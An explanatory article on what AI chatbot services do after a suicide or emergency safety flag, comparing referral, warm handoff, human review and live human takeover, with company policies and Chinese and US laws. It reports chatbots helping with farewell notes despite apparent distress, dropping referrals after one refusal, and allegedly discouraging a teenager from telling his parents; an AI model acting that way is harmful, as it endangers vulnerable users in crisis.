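# Human takeover of a live AI conversation after a critical safety flag: timing, staffing and what the user sees

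## What can happen after a chatbot raises a safety flag

Some users of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write about wanting to die, about hurting someone else or about a medical emergency. The large developers run automated systems that scan for such messages. A safety flag is a signal, from one of these systems or from a questionnaire, that a conversation may involve serious danger to someone. After a flag, some companies leave the model to answer or show the user a helpline number, and some have staff read the chat. A company can also bring in a human operator, meaning a clinician, counsellor or safety employee trained to enter the conversation.

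An invented case illustrates the choices. Ines, 29, is using a general-purpose chatbot late one evening to draft a letter ending the lease on her flat. When the model asks for a forwarding address, she writes that she will not need one. It asks whether she is all right, and she answers that she has decided to end her life tonight, has told nobody, and finds it easier to write this to a machine. A classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for particular content, raises a safety flag on that message. Ines still has the window open and is waiting for a reply.

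The service can respond in six ways, some of which combine.

| Response | Who acts | Who reads the conversation | What Ines must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone | The model | No person | Nothing; she can go on writing |
| Referral: the service gives her a number or link | The model, or an automatic banner | No person | Make the contact herself |
| Warm handoff: the service connects her directly to a person elsewhere and stays until the two are in touch | The service and the crisis line | The crisis counsellor, if the service passes the text on | Accept the connection |
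| Human review with an alert to a third party: staff read the chat without entering it and message someone who may be able to help | Staff, then a relative, chosen contact, school or emergency service | Staff | Nothing; she may not know of it |
| Live takeover: a human operator replaces the model in the same conversation while she is still there | The operator | The operator | Stay and answer |
| Ending the chat | The software, usually with a helpline number as its last message | No person | Look for help elsewhere |

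### The six responses in practice

If the model answers alone, Ines has a reply within seconds and nobody else learns what she wrote. *Study* (Axios, 2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and found that leading models encourage suicide far less often than their predecessors did. But most of the models still helped with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. In Ines's case, the equivalent failure would be a model that expresses concern for her and then finishes the letter to her landlord.

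Chatbots usually respond to an explicit disclosure with a referral, but some drop it as soon as the user declines. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every conversation produced a referral, nearly always in the first reply. The script then declined it with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". With eight of the chatbots, a single refusal ended the referrals in at least half of the conversations, leaving the model to answer alone. Depending on the chatbot, referrals continued through an average of 0.01 to 9.94 refusals out of a possible ten. The test used a programming interface without the banners and other safety layers that consumer apps may add, and it involved no real users.

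Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this kind of referral in its published protocol. When its systems detect possible suicidal thoughts, a banner points the user to crisis services in their region, and Claude stays in the conversation and encourages them to contact a person. Ines would still have to make the call herself and explain her situation again to a stranger.

A warm handoff would spare her the first of these tasks and perhaps the second. The service would open a line to a crisis counsellor, explain the reason, and keep the chat going until the counsellor answered. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The research was done in a paediatric clinic with mental health staff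 on site, a very different setting from a late-night chat with a chatbot. Participants in the workshop behind the primer regarded the handoff from a chatbot as a largely unsolved design problem.

Human review changes nothing on Ines's screen. A staff member reads the exchange and decides whether to alert someone, perhaps a contact she named in advance, as ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, allows with its Trusted Contact feature. Under an August 2025 policy that Saltz and Leibowicz quote, OpenAI might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but did not refer cases of self-harm, for privacy reasons. OpenAI now offers parents alerts about their teenagers. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, tested these alerts on more than a dozen accounts and found that they often came late or not at all, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes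 a day* (2026). OpenAI disputed the test, saying that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert.

In a live takeover, the next message Ines receives comes from a person who has read what she wrote. She doesn't have to call anyone or repeat herself, but she must still be in the chat when the message arrives. The time to first human message is measured from the message that shows danger to the first one she receives from a person. If she closes the window before then, the case counts as abandonment. Chinese regulators have taken up the idea of a takeover, but in early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that brought direct human support to users who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The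 closest published trial is reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026). Clinicians telephoned users of Sona, a mental health chatbot, after a flag, but they could not take over a live conversation because Sona's classifier was designed to read each transcript only after the interaction had ended.

The last option is to close the conversation. Google's policy for Gemini came close to this as of February 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise it as redirecting high-probability prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They object that cutting someone off in a crisis may do harm. Ines, for example, would lose the only conversation in which she had told anyone.

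### Which emergencies are critical

A critical flag is for serious, imminent danger. The user may be about to attempt suicide or hurt themselves, threatening someone else, or describing a medical emergency such as chest pain or an accidental overdose.

Even suicide risk has no clear cutoff. Clinicians distinguish a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts of suicide, and both from a plan, an intent to act and preparation. Ines has stated an intent. People move between these states, sometimes within a single conversation, and nobody can predict an attempt with any certainty. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The most we can expect of a flag, then, is that a trained reader would see danger in the same text.

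Nearly all the public evidence concerns suicide and self-harm. Partnership on AI chose to start there because there is wide agreement that something must be done. Clinicians already have rating scales, and crisis lines can already take referrals. Families have sued developers after suicides, and since January 2026, as Nepal and colleagues note, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. These reasons for the focus on suicide and self-harm have little to do with how common other emergencies are.

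Threats to others have had less attention than self-harm, and possibly less training effort. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, but discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases where a user expressed violent thoughts. Its logs come from people caught up in delusions, so the rates do not describe ordinary users. OpenAI's work since then on risks that emerge over many messages covers both self-harm and harm to others, and the Sona classifier also covered imminent harm to others. Medical emergencies have had almost no attention, and neither Anthropic's protocol nor the list of dangers for Sona's classifier mentions them.

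Findings about suicide may not apply to other kinds of safety flag. When a user threatens someone else, the person in danger is outside the chat, and the user may not want help. A user who has overdosed needs an ambulance sent to their address before they need a counsellor.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a flag works. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations that the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless conversation.

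Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations, ten of which involve real danger. A system with 90% sensitivity flags nine of those ten. If it has 99% specificity, it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless conversations, or about 100 false alarms. Staff then receive about 109 flags. Even with such high sensitivity and specificity, more than 90% of the flags are false because dangerous conversations are rare.

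*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding rates for a real classifier, though one built to find conversations about mental health in general. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% when compared with human reviewers on 370 conversations, and 67% of its flags were correct. Those three figures are consistent only if about one in ten conversations in the sample was about mental health. Among the 10,000 conversations above, the same classifier would raise about 500 false alarms while finding nine dangerous conversations. The human labels were also imperfect, since the two reviewers disagreed on 22 of the 370 conversations.

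A developer can reduce false alarms by making the system stricter about what it flags, but the system will then miss more real cases. Which error matters more depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic has its classifier flag fiction about suicide as well as personal disclosures, and a novelist who is not at risk only sees a banner. If the same flag brought an operator into the novelist's chat or sent a message to her sister, a false alarm would be much more serious.

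### How many users

The best-known estimates of scale come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because the first counts users and the second counts messages, including those with only implicit indicators.

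These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the share amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same share to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million.

To measure this, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, had outside experts review them, and estimated how often such conversations occur in ChatGPT's live traffic. It called the result an initial analysis that might change materially, and warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. It also acknowledged that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. The announcement gave neither error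 rates for the detector nor a margin of error for the estimates. These omissions matter because if the detector wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand, those users would make up two thirds of the 0.15%.

Estimates depend as much on the definition used as on the detector. McBain and colleagues searched 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations for mental health content and found it in 0.21% under a narrow definition and 4.90% under a broad one. Nobody has published a comparable range for suicidal intent. OpenAI's 0.15% also seems to be the most recent estimate from any developer. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots in distress, still relies on it.

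### Where the three positions part

Those who favour live takeover want a trained person to enter the conversation, because the user is already writing there and may never contact anyone else. Supporters of referral want the model to keep talking and direct the user to crisis services, because those services have the staff and training for such work. Others favour unseen review, in which staff read the chat without entering it and alert someone who can go to the user in person.

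They disagree first about whether an operator would reach the user and help. Ines confided in a chatbot partly because it wasn't a person, and she might leave if a person took over. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists some users' preference for talking to AI among the obstacles to any handoff. Referral meets the same reluctance when the user has to decide whether to call. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call.

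These responses also differ in how accurate the flag needs to be, because a false alarm that brings in a stranger or a relative is far more intrusive than one that shows a banner. They differ in speed too. An operator has to join while Ines is still at the keyboard, whereas her sister could act on an alert after the window has closed, if it came soon enough. Staffing limits takeover the most. A banner can appear on a million screens at once, but each flagged conversation occupies an operator for its handling time, which includes writing notes afterwards.

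The service also has to decide what to tell the user, and when. Ines would need to know if a person had replaced the model. If someone instead reviewed her messages unseen, she might not find out until her sister called. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that many people conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear being taken to hospital against their will. If a service announces in advance who may read a chat and whom they may call, some users could stop writing the messages it most needs to see.

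## The case for putting a person into the conversation

The argument for live takeover starts from the concern that people in crisis may not ask for help twice. A referral requires the user to ask again when they may be least able to. If an operator joins the chat, the user only has to keep typing.

Supporters also argue that the operator can read the conversation that led up to the disclosure, and that a trained person can judge how serious the danger is and take responsibility for what happens next.

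### Why the first disclosure may be the only one

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 adults in the United States who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They did so because they could not get to a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. According to the summary in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), none of them reported using a crisis line, although chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

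This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often referrals fail. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and asked each person for one memorable instance of turning to AI. They also counted severe hopelessness without suicidal thoughts as a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues accept that crisis lines help the people who call them, but note that half of American adults who need mental health services never receive any treatment, and that the most common number of therapy sessions attended is one. A service that relies on a second contact needs people to do something that many don't manage even outside a crisis.

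The same study treats turning to a chatbot as a form of seeking help, and interprets it using a model in which people change their behaviour in stages, becoming more prepared before they act. On this reading, Ines has shown some willingness to be helped, and a good response would make her readier to take a positive step while drawing her away from the harmful one. Supporters of takeover can add that this readiness may not last until morning. But the study calls for chatbots to act as bridges to human contact, and a warm handoff would serve that purpose just as well as a takeover.

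### What an operator adds

An operator who opened Ines's chat would see the lease and the missing forwarding address as well as the sentence that set off the classifier. A crisis counsellor starting from nothing would have to draw those details out of her. The advantage may be greatest with teenagers, who tend to disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and a little at a time. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots often miss warning signs scattered over several messages. A person reading the whole exchange could connect them, but only if a flag had brought that person in, and automatic detection is worst at catching scattered hints.

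The operator can then do what clinicians do when a young person discloses suicidal thoughts. They assess how severe and imminent the risk is, involve the emergency services if necessary and encourage the person to tell a parent or another trusted adult. They may also draw up a safety plan, which sets out the person's warning signs, ways of coping and sources of support, and how to keep dangerous items out of reach. Models judge this kind of work less reliably. In one test that Zuromski and colleagues describe, chatbots rated possible replies to a patient with depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts. All of them accepted more replies than expert suicidologists did, and they consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even when the experts thought them clinically wrong.

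Chatbots do best when the risk is obviously low or obviously high, and worst in between, so a human assessor would help most in ambiguous cases. But a critical flag is meant for cases where the risk is obviously high, and most chatbots would recognise a statement like Ines's. Supporters of takeover therefore have to base their case on what happens after the risk is recognised: deciding whether to send an ambulance, finding out whether she is alone, and staying with her until someone arrives.

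They also have to show that a person typing in a chat helps. The closest evidence comes from text-based crisis services. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that these services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful, but that there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Unlike people who text a crisis line, Ines also hasn't chosen to speak to a human.

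The last argument for involving a person is that a person can be held responsible. A counsellor works under supervision, and a clinician also holds a licence that a professional body can withdraw. If Ines died, somebody could ask the operator what she had read, what she decided and why. Putting those questions to a model would have no consequences for it. Responsibility gives a company as much reason for caution as for action, because an operator who reads the chat and misjudges it may expose her employer to a claim. Zuromski and colleagues list duty of care and liability among the unresolved problems of warm handoffs, where the counsellor works for someone else. In a takeover, the operator may be the company's own employee, and the company would struggle to argue that it did not know what was in the chat.

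### Who holds the position

Many clinicians believe that a crisis calls for a human being. The 16 mental health experts interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues regarded human connection as essential in managing one. This does not necessarily mean they would support a takeover, since a friend, a therapist or a helpline could provide that connection. In the Sona trial, for example, clinicians reached users by telephone.

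For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who live with mental health conditions and had used language models for support. The participants found the models useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social situations, which they thought needed human judgement and care. They based this view largely on their own experience of therapy.

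These interviews support the claim that a model should not be alone with someone in Ines's position more strongly than the claim that a person should join the conversation. The participants valued chatbots for responding immediately, not judging them, and letting them disclose things at their own pace. An unexpected operator could take away the last two benefits. Also, someone who is well enough to reflect may say in an interview that a crisis needs a human, but still open the chatbot when the crisis comes.

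Deaths among users have made the question more urgent. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on AI companions, names two American cases at its opening. One of them, the lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI, concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Zuromski and colleagues, citing the Adam Raine Foundation, write that a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him. These are allegations against OpenAI.

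How far such a case supports takeover depends on what the company's systems had detected. If they flagged a user's messages and no member of staff looked at them, that is the failure a takeover is meant to prevent. If they raised no flag, no operator would have been called in, and the remedy would have to start with detection. A chatbot that discourages a teenager from confiding in his parents is a third kind of failure, which a developer could correct in the model without employing operators.

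### China's draft rule

The other case in the Fudan report is a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her teenage son in Florida. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, report that Chinese policy circles frequently cite the case, although China had seen no such highly publicised death. The parties have since settled.

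On 27 December 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft, by 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), to give the agency its Chinese name, was open for comment until 25 January 2026. Article 11 set out three levels of response:

- If a user showed extreme emotions or addiction, the provider had to take "necessary measures" to intervene.
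- If the provider found a high-risk tendency that threatened the user's life, health or property, it had to send prepared replies that comforted the user, encouraged them to seek help and told them how to reach professionals.
- If a user clearly proposed to carry out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly.

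At the third level, live takeover is a legal duty. Ines's message would have met the condition because she said what she was going to do and when. Article 22 would also have required providers to account for their takeovers in the safety assessments they submit to provincial regulators, for instance when they launch a service or reach a million registered users.

The draft set no deadline for the operator to join the conversation and no qualifications for the job. Article 16 required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI and not a natural person, but the draft contained no rule on what to tell them after a person took over.

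*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft with laws in New York and California and finds that they rest on different assumptions about the user. The American laws let adults decide how close they want to be to a machine, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft starts from the user's vulnerability and places the risk within the user's real social relationships. That helps explain why the draft combined takeover by a human operator with a call to the family. It explains less about the takeover itself, since suicide is the one case in which both approaches accept that the law should intervene.

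### What the final measures kept and dropped

Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July. They replace the takeover duty with Article 13, translated in full by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). When a provider discovers that a user is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm, it must intervene with necessary measures, "such as providing corresponding assistance", and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

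| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Human-like AI that offers continuous emotional interaction |
| Extreme emotions | Necessary measures to intervene | Content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help |
| Clear suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | Necessary measures, such as providing assistance |
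| Call to guardian or emergency contact | Required | Required |
| Users who must supply a contact | Minors and older people | All users |
| Threats to property | Prepared replies and details of professional help | For major losses, the same intervention and call as for suicide |
| Safety assessment | Must cover human takeover | Must cover "intervention management" |
| Fines set in the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

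A provider may still use operators, since a takeover would be one way of providing assistance. It may also decide that a stronger message from the model and a call to the emergency contact are enough. In the commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun read the provision as a minimum duty to recognise and respond to risk, with more active intervention once life or major property is clearly in danger.

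The draft required providers to collect contact details from minors and older people when they registered. For a 29-year-old like Ines, a provider would have had to supply an operator but might have had nobody to call. Article 12 of the final measures requires providers to collect contact details from every user. The agencies therefore dropped live takeover by an operator and made it more likely that a third party, such as a relative, would be alerted.

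The final measures cover fewer services than the draft might have. Singer and Sheehan thought the draft's definition was broad enough to include nearly every public chatbot, though they doubted the regulator would apply it that broadly. The final text adds the word "continuous" and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as these involve no continuous emotional interaction. The Han Kun lawyers treat continuity as the decisive test and long-term emotional companionship as the rules' main focus. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the measures probably do not apply to providers outside China.

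Ines was using a general-purpose chatbot to write to her landlord. Even if she lived in Shanghai and used a Chinese service, the provider could argue that the chatbot was acting as a work assistant, so the provider owed her nothing under Article 13. That argument would weaken if she had been confiding in the chatbot for weeks. The rules classify services by their usual use, but a disclosure can come up in any conversation. Article 11 of the draft and Article 13 of the final measures also deal only with dangers to the user, so neither covers what a provider should do when a user threatens somebody else.

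The fines are small for a large company, and a round-the-clock team of operators would cost far more than the largest one. Where no other law sets a punishment, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins put at roughly 15,000 to 30,000 US dollars. The authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which is probably the greater threat.

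### Daum's objection

The final text gives no reason for dropping the takeover requirement. Critics of the draft had raised two problems, one of them practical. Singer and Sheehan called the requirement "striking and logistically complicated", and Geopolitechs predicted in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* that providers would find it extremely difficult to turn the draft's provisions into working measures. Providers could have calculated how many operators a takeover service needs, but none could have treated staffing as a minor matter.

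Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, raised the other problem, which is that a person suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation might make matters worse because the user had thought it was private. Singer and Sheehan, who report the objection, still find the instinct to bring in a human understandable. Accounts collected by Ajmani and colleagues lend Daum's point some support, since their respondents had gone to a chatbot to avoid stigma or burdening other people. If a stranger's arrival drove Ines away, the service itself could no longer help her.

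A defender of takeover can answer that Daum objects mainly to the surprise. A provider could tell users at sign-up that an operator may join in an emergency, and could have the model ask for permission before the operator writes anything. The model might tell Ines that a counsellor is available to continue in this chat, then wait for her to agree. She would keep some control, and nobody would have deceived her about who was reading.

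This addresses the privacy complaint fairly well, but it weakens the original argument. Takeover was supposed to spare Ines a second decision, and asking her permission requires one. That decision is easier than calling a helpline, because she can answer with one word and stay in the chat. If she refuses, the provider must either respect her answer and leave her with the model, or override it and do what Daum warned against.

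The defender can make a better reply by pointing to the final measures. They dropped the operator but still require the provider to contact a guardian or an emergency contact, so the conversation is not private. For Ines, who is afraid of burdening her family, a call to her sister may be a worse intrusion than a message from a counsellor she will never meet. Daum's objection therefore applies to any response in which another person learns what the user wrote, including the one the Chinese agencies kept. It is a reason to prefer takeover to an alert if the operator can settle the matter inside the chat, but not if the operator still calls the sister, because then two people learn what Ines wrote.

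### What Lyra and Talkspace say they offer

Two American companies that already employ or contract with therapists describe something close to a takeover, but their descriptions are marketing claims and include no results.

Lyra Health's *Introducing Lyra AI* (2025) announced a chatbot for people with mild to moderate problems such as burnout, stress and poor sleep. According to the company, a flagging system identifies situations needing immediate escalation and monitoring by a live human provider, and the service can "quickly connect" the member with a live representative of a round-the-clock care team. Lyra does not say how quickly, or whether the representative writes in the same chat, opens another one or telephones. "Connect" could describe a warm handoff at least as well as a takeover. When announced, the chatbot was being piloted with selected customers in the United States and was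 open to people enrolled in Lyra's coaching programme.

Talkspace, an online therapy company, has a chatbot called Tee. ClearHealthCosts, a news site on health care prices, quotes a description in which automatic blocks ensure that a clinician "can step in if the conversation veers too negative". "Step in" suggests that the clinician joins the same conversation, but the clinician is also described as "in-person", which would be an odd term for someone typing into a chat window. It is also unclear whether the clinician watches live or is notified afterwards. "Too negative" is much broader than a stated intention to die, and if Talkspace applied it literally, clinicians would join many conversations in which nobody was in danger.

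Both companies have advantages over the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. They already have clinical staff, and Lyra's pilot users had enrolled in its coaching, so the company knows who they are and they know it employs people. A counsellor joining the chat would surprise them less than it would surprise Ines. Other mental health chatbots refer users to outside services instead. ClearHealthCosts found that Youper, for example, tells users it is not an emergency service and cannot provide crisis intervention, and gives them telephone numbers for services that can.

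### The call to test warm handoffs

No company has published results from a takeover, so the most developed research proposal concerns the nearest alternative. Zuromski and three colleagues at the American text service Crisis Text Line propose an agenda for studying chatbots and suicide risk among people under 18. They consider giving the user a phone number or a website the bare minimum, because it shifts responsibility for the next step from the chatbot to the user.

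Their first step would be to find out how often young people use the services that chatbots recommend. Some companies now let users contact a crisis line from within the chat, but none has reported publicly whether young people do so. The companies hold the data on clicks and the crisis lines know who made contact, so researchers would need both to cooperate. Their second step would be to test whether a chatbot can identify and respond to what is stopping a young person from seeking help, such as fear of hospital or of a parent finding out. Outside chatbots, programmes that gently challenge a person's reluctance have increased use of crisis services.

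The third proposal is to test whether a warm handoff improves engagement and outcomes compared with a referral. The researchers work for an organisation that might receive such transfers, so they have an interest in the result but also know the work unusually well. They do not assume that the handoff would succeed.

Such a trial would also test the central assumption behind takeover. If teenagers who ignore a phone number accept a counsellor whom the chatbot has already contacted, then the effort of making a second contact was a large part of what stopped them, and takeover, which requires even less effort, becomes more plausible. If they refuse the counsellor too, the obstacle is more likely to be reluctance to talk to a person, and bringing one into the chat would not remove it. The trial would need a plan for cases where the chatbot has promised a counsellor and none is free.

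## The case for keeping the model in the conversation and referring the user elsewhere

Supporters of referral think a chatbot company should make crisis lines easy to reach and leave the counselling to them, while its model keeps talking to the user. Crisis lines already employ counsellors, so a developer that shows a user a helpline number does not have to find an available counsellor itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all handle suicide and self-harm roughly this way, and American laws on companion chatbots require little more. The approach works only if the model answers safely for as long as the user stays and a reasonable number of users contact the service they are referred to.

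### Why developers refer users to crisis lines

Crisis lines have trained staff who know what help is available locally. Anthropic's undated help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that responders can help a caller make a safety plan and point them to community resources. A chatbot company's own operators would need the same local knowledge everywhere the chatbot has users. For a user in Lisbon, for example, an operator would have to write in Portuguese in the middle of the night and know which clinic could see the user in the morning. A referral needs only an accurate directory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use ThroughLine's list of verified helplines, which Anthropic says covers more than 170 countries.

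Referral also protects the user's privacy. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company does not share conversations with crisis lines, whose counsellors cannot see a user's account. Anthropic makes the same promise. Ines could therefore accept a referral without a stranger reading what she wrote. However, ChatGPT users who have set up a Trusted Contact accept that trained reviewers may read a flagged chat.

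The model is also available immediately, and it is still there if the helpline is busy or Ines hangs up. Anthropic defends keeping Claude in the conversation on the grounds that reducing isolation, helping people regulate their emotions and making them feel heard are considered critical in crisis intervention. A human operator could do all of this too, probably better, but only after joining the conversation. Supporters of referral need to show that a model and a helpline together serve Ines better than an operator who may come late or not at all, not that a model is as good as a counsellor.

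### What users see in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI changes both what the user sees and how the model behaves. When its systems detect possible distress, a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in" may appear, with local helplines one click away. The systems can react to what the user types or to pages open in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

The user may also get a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. Under that system, another model might have taken over Ines's conversation.

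In May 2026 OpenAI added a form of memory. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. If Ines had written on Monday that she wanted to die, then opened a new chat on Thursday about her lease, a note from Monday could change how the model interpreted the missing forwarding address.

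A sample reply that OpenAI published in October 2025 shows what the model might say next. The user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or the US crisis line, 988. It then writes "Let's keep talking" and asks which part is most frightening. The reply is kind, but its ending gives the user a reason to keep typing instead of calling. Any model that keeps talking with users while referring them elsewhere will face this difficulty.

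Claude's crisis banner comes from a detection system separate from the model. It lists helplines and links to a safety plan tool from Koko, a mental health nonprofit, that takes about five minutes. The user can dismiss the banner, and once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. If it had appeared at nine because Ines was discussing a sad novel, it would not appear again when she announced her intention at ten. Claude would then have to refer her to help in its own reply, as Anthropic trains it to do.

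Google changed its approach in April 2026, when *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a "one-touch" panel for Gemini users in a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. From the panel, users can call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, so Gemini no longer seems to follow the February policy of redirecting such users without continuing the conversation. Google also promised crisis lines $30 million over three years, which gives some recognition that referrals add to their work. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports the change in the context of a growing number of lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm.

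| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A short check-in with local helplines | A banner with local helplines and a safety plan tool | A panel for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line |
| How long it stays | Not stated | Until dismissed; no new banner for about two hours | The rest of the conversation |
| What the helpline receives from the chat | Nothing | Nothing | Not stated |
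| What the model does next | Calms the user, refuses harmful details and suggests other people to talk to | Stays supportive and encourages contact with people | Encourages the user to seek help and avoids endorsing urges to self-harm |

### OpenAI's plan for a network of therapists

OpenAI once considered doing more than this. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT. It wanted to connect users to therapists before an acute crisis, so the network would have reached them at an earlier stage than a live takeover does. It might have worked like a warm handoff or just let users book appointments.

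There has been no public sign of a launch since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, does not mention the network. It announces Trusted Contact, which OpenAI proposed in the same August post and released to users in May. OpenAI has not said that it dropped the therapist network, but so far it has built Trusted Contact, which did not require recruiting therapists.

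For a user without a Trusted Contact, referral is still the main response. In September, NPR (2026) asked ChatGPT what it would do for such a person, and ChatGPT answered that it could respond supportively and urge them to contact a loved one or 988. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, and ChatGPT had just told the reporter's colleague that it could not see a Trusted Contact feature. However, its answer matches OpenAI's published descriptions.

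### What American laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, makes referral a condition of offering a companion chatbot (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). The company must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include a notification that refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must also publish the protocol and use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Users can sue over violations and claim statutory damages. None of these duties requires a person to read or enter the chat.

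California's law probably covers more services than China's final measures do. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. Gluck thinks the definition may include multipurpose assistants, so the law could cover Ines even though she had opened the chatbot to write to her landlord.

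From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. The number will show how often a notification appeared, but a company could report it without knowing how many people clicked on the notification or spoke to anyone.

Two 2026 laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 go somewhat further. Oregon's SB 1546 requires a referral to 988 with contact details and a link, and lets the chatbot offer a youth line instead if the user is under 25. If the user still expresses suicidal thoughts or intent after the referral, the protocol must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The law does not define the phrase, and Gluck notes that it leaves open whether companies must do more than provide resources. A live takeover would presumably qualify, but a firmer second referral might too. It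 would be harder to defend a chatbot that stopped mentioning help after one refusal, as several did in the tests by Nepal and colleagues.

However, Oregon defines a companion more narrowly than California does. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship, which includes remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so the definition may not cover a general-purpose chatbot. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) puts damages at $1,000 per violation for services it does cover.

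Washington's HB 2225 is the only one of the three to mention human involvement in the response. Its protocol must provide "automated or human-mediated responses" that refer users to crisis resources. A company may therefore put a person in the chat, but that person's legal task would be to make the referral, which software can also do.

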